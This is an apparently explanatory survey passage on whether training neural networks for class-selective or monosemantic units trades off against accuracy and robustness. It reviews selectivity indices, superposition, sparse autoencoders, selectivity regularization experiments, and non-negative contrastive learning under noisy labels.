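# Trade-offs between training for interpretable units and model robustness

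## Interpretable units, robustness and the expected trade-off

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each position in such a list is a unit. In most trained networks, a unit has no obvious meaning. It may respond to photographs of both phones and rulers, or to several unrelated words. Some training methods are designed to make units easier to interpret. They reward units that respond to one class of input, penalize layers in which many units are active at once, set most connections to zero, or alter the architecture. Researchers hope this will let people check what a model computes. It is less clear how these methods affect performance, especially robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up when inputs are noisy or when someone has altered them to cause an error.

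### Units and their descriptions

The simplest unit is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of an image, the unit is usually a feature map, the grid of one filter's responses across the image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average over that grid to get one number per image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" more broadly for anything in a network that yields a single number, including mixtures of neurons. The narrower sense applies to training methods that act on a layer's coordinates one by one.

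Researchers began to study single units because some turned out to be interpretable. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the units of several image networks with about 1,200 labelled visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the image regions where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the regions people had labelled. One example is a unit that detects table lamps in a network whose training labels named only kinds of place. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reported detectors for many kinds of object in a scene classifier. Such units are convenient for an auditor, who can find them without a second model and switch them off to see the effect. However, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) still describes most neurons in large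 models as hard to interpret.

An interpretable unit is one whose activity a person can correctly describe in terms of one or a few concepts. A correct description must fit the inputs that activate the unit and exclude those that do not. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit activates for the first three. "Animal" fits those three pictures, but it also fits the other three. "Dog" misses the cat. One fair score divides the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the unit by the number that do either, which gives 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". Perhaps the most common test shows a rater only the pictures that activate the unit, and it would have rated "animal" as perfect. Of the 18 scoring methods that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, only five passed two simple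 checks for descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

### Why the axes matter

The activity of a layer with two units can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the units as the two axes. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees gives two new coordinates, each a mixture of the old ones, without losing any information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states that applying an invertible linear transformation M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow leaves the model computing the same function on different axes. Where this freedom exists, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The residual stream of a transformer language model, the running sum to which every block adds its output, has this freedom.

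Most hidden layers apply an activation function to each unit separately, so their axes can't be rotated freely. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives a different result if the axes are rotated first. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and expect concepts to line up with them more often than by chance. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) confirmed that activity tends to cluster around the axes determined by the activation function.

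Bau and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that the interpretability of a layer's units depends heavily on the choice of axes. They took a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an early image network, and rotated it at random. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotated layer carried exactly the same information for classification, since the next layer can undo the rotation. A network can therefore be accurate without interpretable units. Because the rotation came after training, the experiment does not show how training for interpretable units affects performance.

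The choice of axes matters in language models too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the hidden neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, where an activation function acts on each neuron, than when they used the coordinates of those blocks' outputs. With a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough.

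In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) then searched the same model across ten million prompts for small groups of neurons that work together. One group of six promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, so even a readable neuron may be only part of the mechanism. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, which is better than the reputation of single neurons would suggest, though most prompts had no such explanation.

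### Class selectivity

For classifiers, a common way to put a number on a unit is class selectivity. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted the index from neuroscience, where researchers use similar ones for recordings from single cells. The experimenter averages the unit's activity over all test inputs of each class, takes the highest of these averages, μmax, and the mean over the remaining classes, μrest, and computes

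SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest).

A unit with a mean activity of 0.9 for its preferred class and 0.3 for the rest has a selectivity index (SI) of (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The index depends only on the ratio of the two activities, so three to one always gives 0.5. Equal activity gives 0, and a unit that responds to a single class gives 1. Leavitt and Morcos measured averages of 0.35 and 0.22 in two ordinary image classifiers. A unit at 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. Because the index is differentiable, training can raise or lower it directly, as later experiments on accuracy do.

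A unit with a high index responds more to one class on average, but it may still be a poor detector of that class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied an AlexNet unit with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most, but the unit did not activate at all for 72 of the 1,241 monarch images. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. Monarchs were so rare among the roughly 720,000 images that even a modest false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

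### Selectivity, meaning and sparsity

Selectivity describes how a unit responds to classes, while monosemanticity describes how it responds to concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. Training methods often encourage one of these properties in the hope of getting the others.

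The index can be high for a polysemantic unit and low for a unit that one word describes. In a classifier with ten classes, a unit might average 0.9 for school buses, 0.9 for butterflies and 0 for the other eight. The mean over the nine non-preferred classes is then 0.1, so the index is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8, and with a hundred classes it would be 0.98. In a classifier of ten scenes, five of which are rooms that often contain lamps, a lamp unit that averages 0.5 for each of the five rooms and 0 elsewhere has an index of only 0.38. If a regularizer (a term or procedure added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) rewarded a high index, it would favour the bus-and-butterfly unit over the lamp unit.

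Sparsity is also an unreliable proxy for interpretability. A unit that fires on only one image in a thousand can still respond to both parrots and rulers. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, a blog essay, warns that representations can be sparse but still polysemantic. Nor does selectivity guarantee sparsity. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity strongly enough to reduce accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs.

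In a weight-sparse network, most connection weights are exactly zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one way to train such a network, which is to keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. A unit with three incoming connections is easier to trace to its sources than one with three thousand, but it may still be active on every input.

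Monosemanticity itself is hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a unit by how much the images that activate it resemble one another. For each pair of images n and m they take a similarity sₙₘ from a separate image network and weight it by the product of the unit's two activities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

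MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

Suppose two parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with a photograph of a ruler. A unit fully active on the parrots alone scores 0.9. A unit fully active on all three images scores the average over the three pairs, (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37. In a test with 1,000 questions, people picked the more focused of two sets of images, and their choices matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two sets' scores were closest and 100% when they were furthest apart.

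Newer measures use other references. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measures the share of a unit's activation energy that comes from one known cluster of inputs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) checks whether the inputs that activate a unit also share other active units. A poor reference makes such a score unreliable, and scores from different measures are not comparable.

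### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. A layer with n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to fit five input features, standing in for concepts, into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

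In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers on each neighbour at cos 72° ≈ 0.31. This false activation is called interference. The reading on the two farther directions is −0.81, which a ReLU removes.

If a layer holds more concepts than it has units, some units must be polysemantic, but polysemantic units don't always mean that a layer has too few units. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and point to a 2024 result in which polysemantic units arise even though there are enough units for every concept. Making such units monosemantic would not necessarily reduce the layer's capacity.

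A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that is meant to undo superposition after the original model has been trained, without changing that model. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activity v from a few active features in a large dictionary. The simplest version minimizes ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where v̂ is the reconstruction, f is the list of feature activities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on those activities.

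Pach and colleagues trained such autoencoders on CLIP, a model that links images and text. In each layer they tested, the best original unit had a monosemanticity score of 0.01, while the best feature of an autoencoder of the same width scored at least 0.57. The low scores are limited evidence against the original units, because most of these measurements came from the residual stream, where single axes have no special status. Arora and colleagues studied hidden neurons instead and found that these neurons give as sparse a description of the verb-agreement task as autoencoder features do.

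### Four outcomes and the alignment tax

Discussions of the trade-offs of interpretable units often conflate four outcomes. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. Average-case robustness is accuracy on inputs degraded by noise, blur, weather or other changes not chosen to fool the model. Worst-case, or adversarial, robustness is accuracy when an attacker alters each input, within a limit on the size of the change, to make that particular model fail. Capability for a given compute budget is how well a model performs for a fixed amount of computation, and it matters most for language models, whose training is expensive.

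Robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial attacks can change independently. Random noise spreads over thousands of pixels and mostly misses the few directions in which a model is fragile, whereas an attacker targets those directions. Accuracy under a known attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack can reduce it further.

An alignment tax is the performance, compute or time that developers give up to make a model safer or easier to oversee. Whether training for interpretable units has an alignment tax depends on which outcome is measured. The fair comparison is with the same kind of network after ordinary training.

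| Outcome | What would count as a tax | What would count as a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | More errors on ordinary test inputs | Fewer errors on ordinary test inputs |
| Average-case robustness | Lower accuracy on corrupted inputs | Higher accuracy on corrupted inputs |
| Worst-case robustness | Lower accuracy under attacks of the same size | Higher accuracy that survives attacks designed for the new model |
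| Capability per unit of compute | More compute for the same performance | Less compute for the same performance |

The drop in accuracy from clean to noisy images can mislead when clean accuracy also changes. Suppose that an ordinary network classifies 92% of clean images and 60% of noisy ones correctly, and that an interpretable variant manages 86% and 60%. The variant is six points worse on clean images and no better on noisy ones, but a report could present it as more robust because its accuracy drops by 26 points instead of 32. Comparisons also need to account for training compute, since a model may match its ordinary counterpart only after ten times as much.

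### Two expectations and four positions

If superposition lets a layer hold more concepts than it has dimensions, limiting each unit to one concept removes that extra capacity. In the two-dimensional example, the layer would go back from five features to two. The loss should fall mainly on rare or less useful concepts, since a network with limited capacity does best to keep the important ones free of interference. Dravid and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Neurons that recur across independently trained models became more selective as the models grew. But their number rose only as the total neuron count to the power of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so ten times as many neurons brought three to five times as many recurring ones. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to features competing for a limited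 number of neurons. If they are right, increasing model size alone will not prevent the loss of capacity from limiting each unit to one concept.

Interpretable units might instead make a model more robust by reducing interference between concepts. When concepts share directions, disturbing one also disturbs the others, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. With one concept per unit, this interference disappears, so later layers should receive a cleaner signal and the model should be harder to mislead. Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence from toy networks that links superposition to adversarial examples. For ordinary noise, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that more interpretable units were also more robust to white noise, though the relationship was weak. However, a network may still be inaccurate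 even if its units respond steadily. Interference also does little harm when concepts rarely occur together, which is the condition under which superposition arises.

Both expectations could be right, since losing capacity would mainly affect clean accuracy and compute, while reducing interference would mainly affect robustness. Researchers nonetheless hold four different positions. Some think interpretable units reduce accuracy, a view Leavitt and Morcos state in the title of their paper. Others expect such units to improve robustness because they see interference as a source of error. Designers of new architectures argue that a suitable activation function or layer can make units interpretable with almost no trade-off. Others would leave training unchanged and interpret the finished model, either with sparse autoencoders or, as Arora and colleagues propose, by reading its existing neurons.

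## The case that selective units cost accuracy

The view that interpretable units reduce accuracy rests mainly on image classifiers that Leavitt and Morcos trained to have more or less selective units than usual. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean SI.

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Mean SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each hidden layer and then over the layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, do not dominate. α determines whether training raises or lowers selectivity, and how strongly. With α = 1, raising mean selectivity by 0.1 lowers the loss as much as reducing cross-entropy by 0.1. With a negative α, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity.

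Earlier studies had mostly deleted single units from trained networks, and their results conflicted. Deletion shows how much a trained network depends on a unit, but the other units developed with that unit in place. If several units carry the same information, deleting one does little damage even when the information is essential. Deletion also cannot show whether a network would have done just as well if it had never developed selective units. Training with a selectivity term can test this, because the whole network adapts to the term as it learns.

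### More and less selective networks

Leavitt and Morcos trained three convolutional networks: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. For each value of α they trained 20 copies from different random seeds, enough to tell small effects from chance.

After ordinary training, ResNet18 classified 51.57% of test images correctly, with a mean selectivity of 0.35. Penalizing selectivity at α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Every penalty tested between α = −0.1 and α = −2.5 improved accuracy. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its level after ordinary training. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

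The other two networks lost little accuracy when selectivity fell, though neither improved. ResNet20 started at a mean selectivity of 0.22. Reducing this by a factor of about 2.5 did not change accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. VGG16 started at 0.35 and lost half a point when selectivity fell to a fifth of that, and about one point when it fell to a tenth. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks. ResNet20 had lost five points by α = 0.7, and VGG16 was measurably worse at α = 0.1.

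The case against adding selectivity is stronger than the case for removing it. Training that increased selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, but training that reduced selectivity improved accuracy in only one. Some of that improvement may have come from reduced overfitting, which is an effect of many training constraints, rather than from lower selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos did not compare their constraint with a different regularizer of similar strength.

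Leavitt and Morcos tested simpler explanations for the damage. In ResNet20, strong rewards for selectivity left many units dead, meaning they output zero for every image, and a network with fewer working units has less capacity. Replacing ReLU with a variant that lets a fraction of each negative value through eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. Most units stayed active on most images, so inactivity alone did not explain their selectivity. Restricting the reward to the first three layers, or to the last three, also reduced accuracy. The result for the last three surprised them, because the layers next to the output have to separate the classes anyway.

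The regularizer also affects training time. An ordinary ResNet18 needed about 35 epochs, or passes through the training data, to reach 95% of its best accuracy. With α between −2 and 1, reaching that point took up to 51 epochs. A setting that improves final accuracy may therefore still require more compute.

### Removed or only rotated

Rotating a layer's activations loses no information, so a network could avoid a penalty on the selectivity of single units without changing what it represents. It could replace a cat unit and a dog unit with two units that each respond to a different mixture of cats and dogs. The selectivity index would fall, but the layer would still have one direction for each class.

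Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the representation. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of units in one layer that best match linear combinations of units in another. The resulting distance is zero if one layer is a rotation, or any other invertible linear transformation, of the other. Networks trained from different seeds never match exactly, so Leavitt and Morcos first measured the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same penalty, then the distances from those networks to 20 ordinary ones. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, the two sets of distances should have been similar. The penalized networks were further from the ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18.

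For the second check, they searched each layer for the rotation that made its coordinates as class-selective as possible. They could recover less selectivity as the penalty grew. Together, the checks are good evidence that the penalty reduced selectivity rather than only hiding it in combinations of units.

These results do not show that the penalty removed all of the selectivity. A larger canonical correlation distance means that the representation changed by more than a linear transformation, but it does not show what the change was. Leavitt and Morcos call the result of their search an upper bound on the selectivity in a layer, but an optimizer can miss the best rotation, so the true maximum may be higher. Even the selectivity they recovered was consistently higher than that of the individual units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly depended on the penalty.

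The search also considered only directions perpendicular to each other, so it could miss class-selective directions in a layer with superposition. The uncertainty matters less for the experiments that rewarded selectivity, because the units themselves became more selective and accuracy fell.

### From class selectivity to interpretability

A class is only one kind of concept, so evidence against class-selective units does not show that interpretable units in general are harmful. A unit that detects fur, like the lamp unit in the scene classifier, has one clear meaning but responds to many classes. If 40 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet were furry, the unit could reach a selectivity index of 1 only by ceasing to respond to 39 of them. It would be no easier to describe, and the network would lose a feature that helps with all 40.

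Image classifiers reuse edges, textures and parts across many classes, and rewarding class selectivity discourages this, which may explain much of the loss of accuracy. A regularizer that rewarded units for representing one concept, even if that concept was not a class, would not penalize a unit that detects fur across many classes. Its effect on accuracy could be quite different, and Leavitt and Morcos did not measure it.

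The index is also a disputed measure of selectivity. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet. Of the 2,239 units they examined in one late layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on a nearly identical index, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class. On a stricter measure, the best unit in the network scored 0.08, meaning that only 8% of the images of its preferred class activated it more than every image from other classes did.

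Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the units. They generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3% of units, or about 11 units. The object they named never matched the unit's highest-scoring class on the index. For one unit, volunteers saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its highest-scoring class was "monitor". Generated images are an imperfect guide to what a unit does, and the sample is small, but this is direct evidence that a unit's preferred class can be a poor description of it.

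Leavitt and Morcos had also measured precision in their own networks. Penalizing selectivity lowered precision, and rewarding selectivity raised it in ResNet18. In ResNet20, precision and the selectivity index diverged when the reward was strong. To explain how this can happen, they give the example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and nothing else, which has a selectivity index of 1 but a precision of only 0.11 over 1,000 images. The networks with the strongest rewards are therefore poor evidence about interpretable units. Those with weaker rewards are better evidence, because both measures rose and accuracy still fell.

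The networks were also small and trained only to classify images, a limit that Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge. A larger network might have enough units for some to respond to single classes while others represent features that classes share. Their experiments show that pushing every hidden unit towards a single class reduces accuracy in small convolutional networks, but not whether limiting each unit to one concept also reduces accuracy.

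### Selectivity at the start of training

If networks do well with less selectivity, it is unclear why they develop it at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, using ResNet-50, a larger network, trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote the paper, so it extends their work but does not independently replicate it.

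Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell quickly in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = −20, which is far stronger than the range of −1 to −5 beyond which accuracy had dropped badly in the earlier networks. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was significantly lower throughout training. When it began after five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained without it. Starting the penalty after one, two, three or four epochs also did little harm, which narrowed the critical period to the first epoch. A network penalized for only the first few epochs did recover, but this took more than 20 epochs.

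Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units give the network a crude early solution. At the start of training, the representations in early and late layers are very similar, so a late layer could pass on class information from an early one. This similarity is consistent with the idea but does not prove it.

Selectivity therefore seems dispensable in the early and middle layers of a trained network but useful while those layers are starting to learn. The timing of a regularizer can matter as much as its strength, so a penalty applied from the first step may reduce accuracy more than necessary. However, when Ranadive and colleagues rewarded selectivity during the early epochs, when it seems most useful, the network did not learn any better, so the importance of timing does not strengthen the case for making units more selective.

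### Monosemantic neurons in language models

In language models, which do not sort their inputs into a fixed set of classes, researchers have studied monosemantic neurons instead. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They had noticed that switching off a neuron for French damaged a small language model more than a large one. This is only a correlation with size, so they tried to reduce monosemanticity directly during training.

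They scored each neuron by how unusual its current output z was:

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²,

where z̄ is the neuron's average output and S² its variance. If a neuron has an average of 1 and a variance of 4, and outputs 7 when the input contains a cat, the score is 36/4 = 9. The score is cheap to compute during training and needs no list of concepts. But it measures how rare and strong a response is, so a neuron that responds strongly to both cats and tax forms, and seldom to anything else, also gets a high score.

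Wang and colleagues then had to suppress the high-scoring neurons. Subtracting 6 from the cat neuron's output of 7 gives the later layers the uninformative average of 1. But the network needs a larger value there to recognize the cat, so training pushes the neuron's output up towards 8. They instead passed on 8 minus the neuron's output. This also equals 1, but training can increase it only by pushing the neuron's output down towards 6. Meanwhile, the later layers learn to rely on other neurons.

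When the method was used during fine-tuning, the average score of BERT, an early language model, on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after the settings were tuned. Three sizes of Swin Transformer, an image model, gained at most 0.2 points on ImageNet, or 0.3 after tuning. Only the language result met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and its baseline came from the original BERT paper, not from a new run.

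The comparison with simpler methods further weakens the result. In the paper's measurements, simple subtraction made neurons in the largest image model slightly more monosemantic, but in the middle-sized model it raised accuracy by 0.2 points, as much as the untuned version of the paper's method did. A change in monosemanticity therefore probably doesn't explain that gain. Interfering with a few very active neurons may be enough to raise accuracy, much as random noise during training can.

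In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They first disputed the link between monosemanticity and model size. Using a different measure, based on each neuron's input weights and bias, they found no consistent trend with size across versions of GPT-2 or across the Pythia family of language models. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model appeared more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model appeared less so than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. They also warned that models of different sizes can differ in their training data and methods.

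Yan and colleagues then looked at how a single model changed under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They found that DPO made the model's internal activity less similar from one input to another, which they took as a sign of monosemanticity. They added a penalty on correlated activity to strengthen the effect. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the outputs met the criteria of three tests, covering toxic text, the reframing of negative thoughts, and sycophancy.

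| Model and test | DPO | DPO with a sparsity penalty | DPO with the decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

The improvements are much larger than those of Wang and colleagues, especially for Llama 2. But it is doubtful that monosemantic neurons caused them, because the similarity measure does not depend on whether neurons are monosemantic. Suppose two inputs produce the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a two-neuron layer. Each neuron responds to one input, and the similarity between the inputs is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally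 to both inputs, but the similarity is still zero. Rotation never changes this measure, although it can destroy the interpretability of single units, as Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet.

Yan and colleagues offer some further support. Their penalty also increased the variance across neurons in the deeper layers, which they read as a sign of sparser activity, and the strongest neurons in the last layer promoted related words, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". But sparse activity can still be polysemantic, and a few lists of words cannot show that neurons in general became easier to interpret. The penalty may instead have worked because, as they also suggest, it stops the model from overfitting to a small set of preferences.

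In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) replied with more evidence on model size and a test in pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text. They confirmed that neurons that earlier probing had identified as monosemantic get high φ scores for the right inputs. This supports the score but does not show that every high-scoring neuron is monosemantic. In 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, the response to a neuron's preferred feature stood out less as the models grew. This decline need not mean that selective neurons hold larger models back. In the scaling results of Dravid and colleagues, the recurring neurons became more selective but made up a shrinking share of the total.

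In the pretraining test, Wang and colleagues penalized the 2% of units with the highest scores in two middle layers. They trained models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of Pythia's usual number of steps. Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about 2% in relative terms, from 56.4% to 57.5% for the largest model. Gains on one of the tests, ARC-Challenge, mean little because most of its questions have four options and every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the middle-sized model the same average improvement.

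The penalty also acted on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, where single coordinates have no special status, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the hidden neurons inside them.

Wang and colleagues suppressed rare, strong responses and measured performance on standard benchmarks, while Yan and colleagues made activity differ more between inputs and measured how well models followed preferences. The two groups therefore did not really test opposite treatments of the same property, and both interventions could help without settling whether monosemantic neurons do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, also treats the question as unsettled.

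Monosemantic neurons can be part of a good solution when training does not force them to appear. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* reports experiments on small networks whose artificial data fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct answer. With a ReLU activation, about 16% of the active neurons specialized in one cluster, and about two-thirds of those were mostly active on that cluster alone. With a gated activation, which multiplies two signals together, the figures were 44% and 96%, and the network needed less data than with ReLU. The networks learned from fewer examples than methods that look for one small set of features shared by all the data. The paper does not compare them with similar networks prevented from specializing, so the advantage cannot be credited to monosemantic neurons alone. The experiments also don't show what happens when training forces more neurons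 to specialize than otherwise would.

A more direct test would train a transformer with a reward for monosemantic hidden neurons, confirm with human raters that the neurons had become easier to interpret, and compare the model with an ordinary one trained on the same compute. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a replication of Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity experiments in transformers. The 2025 pretraining study is the closest follow-up, but it is largely by the same group as the original and only tests suppression.

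## The case that single-concept features make models more robust

Researchers who report that interpretable units reduce accuracy usually measure it on clean data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that monosemantic features do better when the data are noisy, scarce or unlike the training data. They attribute this to better separation between classes, which makes a classifier built on these features less likely to overfit to noise and gives it a more reliable decision boundary. They connect this to an older hypothesis that interpretability and robustness go together, as they seem to in human decisions.

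Zhang and colleagues use "robustness" broadly to cover accuracy on noisy or unusual images, learning from wrong labels, learning from few examples, and keeping a language model's safety training intact during later training. Their largest gains come from learning with wrong labels, where the test images are clean.

### Two ways to get monosemantic features

The main experiments start from contrastive learning, which trains an image network without labels. The baseline is a standard method called SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and the network turns each copy into a list of features. Training makes the lists similar for copies of the same photograph and dissimilar for different photographs. For an image x, another copy x⁺ of the same photograph, and other images xᵢ⁻, the loss is

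loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻))) ],

where the dot multiplies two lists feature by feature and adds up the results. Rotating all the lists together leaves every dot product, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) removes that freedom by applying a ReLU to the features, so that none can be negative. Suppose an ordinary network represents a cat as (1, 1) and a truck as (1, −1). The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two images count as unrelated in the loss even though the first feature is equally active for both. Without negative numbers, the terms can't cancel, so the dot product is zero only if the two images share no active feature. The network therefore has to represent cats and trucks with separate features, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees would produce a negative number,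 which a ReLU cannot output.

In practice, about 90% of the features are zero for any one image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, each feature of the best solution measures the probability that an image belongs to one hidden class, such as a breed of dog. They assume that both copies of a photograph are independent draws from the same hidden class, and that every hidden class has at least one image that belongs to no other class.

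The constraint leaves some features that never activate, 86 out of 512 in one case, which wastes capacity. The loss also discourages features that different classes share. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026), an extension of the method, gives the example of a bird and a plane against the same sky. Training pushes the two images apart, so it suppresses the feature for sky, even though "sky" is a clear concept. Rewarding class selectivity creates a similar problem.

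The second way is to leave the SimCLR network unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder on its features. The autoencoder has 2,048 features. For each image, it keeps the 256 largest and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues then use these sparse features in place of SimCLR's.

### Learning from wrong labels

To compare the three kinds of features, Zhang and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe, a single-layer classifier, on its features. They randomly replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and tested the probe on correctly labelled images. Accuracy (in %) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, was as follows:

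| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

With correct labels, the three are nearly equal. With 90% wrong labels, non-negative features reach 48.1% accuracy, against 34.5% for ordinary ones (34.4% in the paper's first version, from 2024). The wrong labels are spread over 99 classes, so each appears on only about 0.9% of a class's images, while the correct label appears on 10%. A probe can therefore find the right answer by averaging over many images, but not by memorizing individual ones.

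On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, non-negative features lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct (from 54.6% to 52.8%) and raised it by 9.6 points when 90% of the labels were wrong (from 35.4% to 45.0%). The sparse autoencoder raised accuracy by only 2.6 points with 90% wrong labels.

### Monosemantic or merely sparse

All three kinds of features have the same width of 2,048, so width does not explain the monosemantic features' gains. But nearly all ordinary features are active on every image, compared with 256 in the sparse autoencoder and roughly 200 in the non-negative network, if its usual 90% sparsity holds. Having fewer active inputs per image may make it harder for a probe to memorize wrong labels, whatever those inputs represent.

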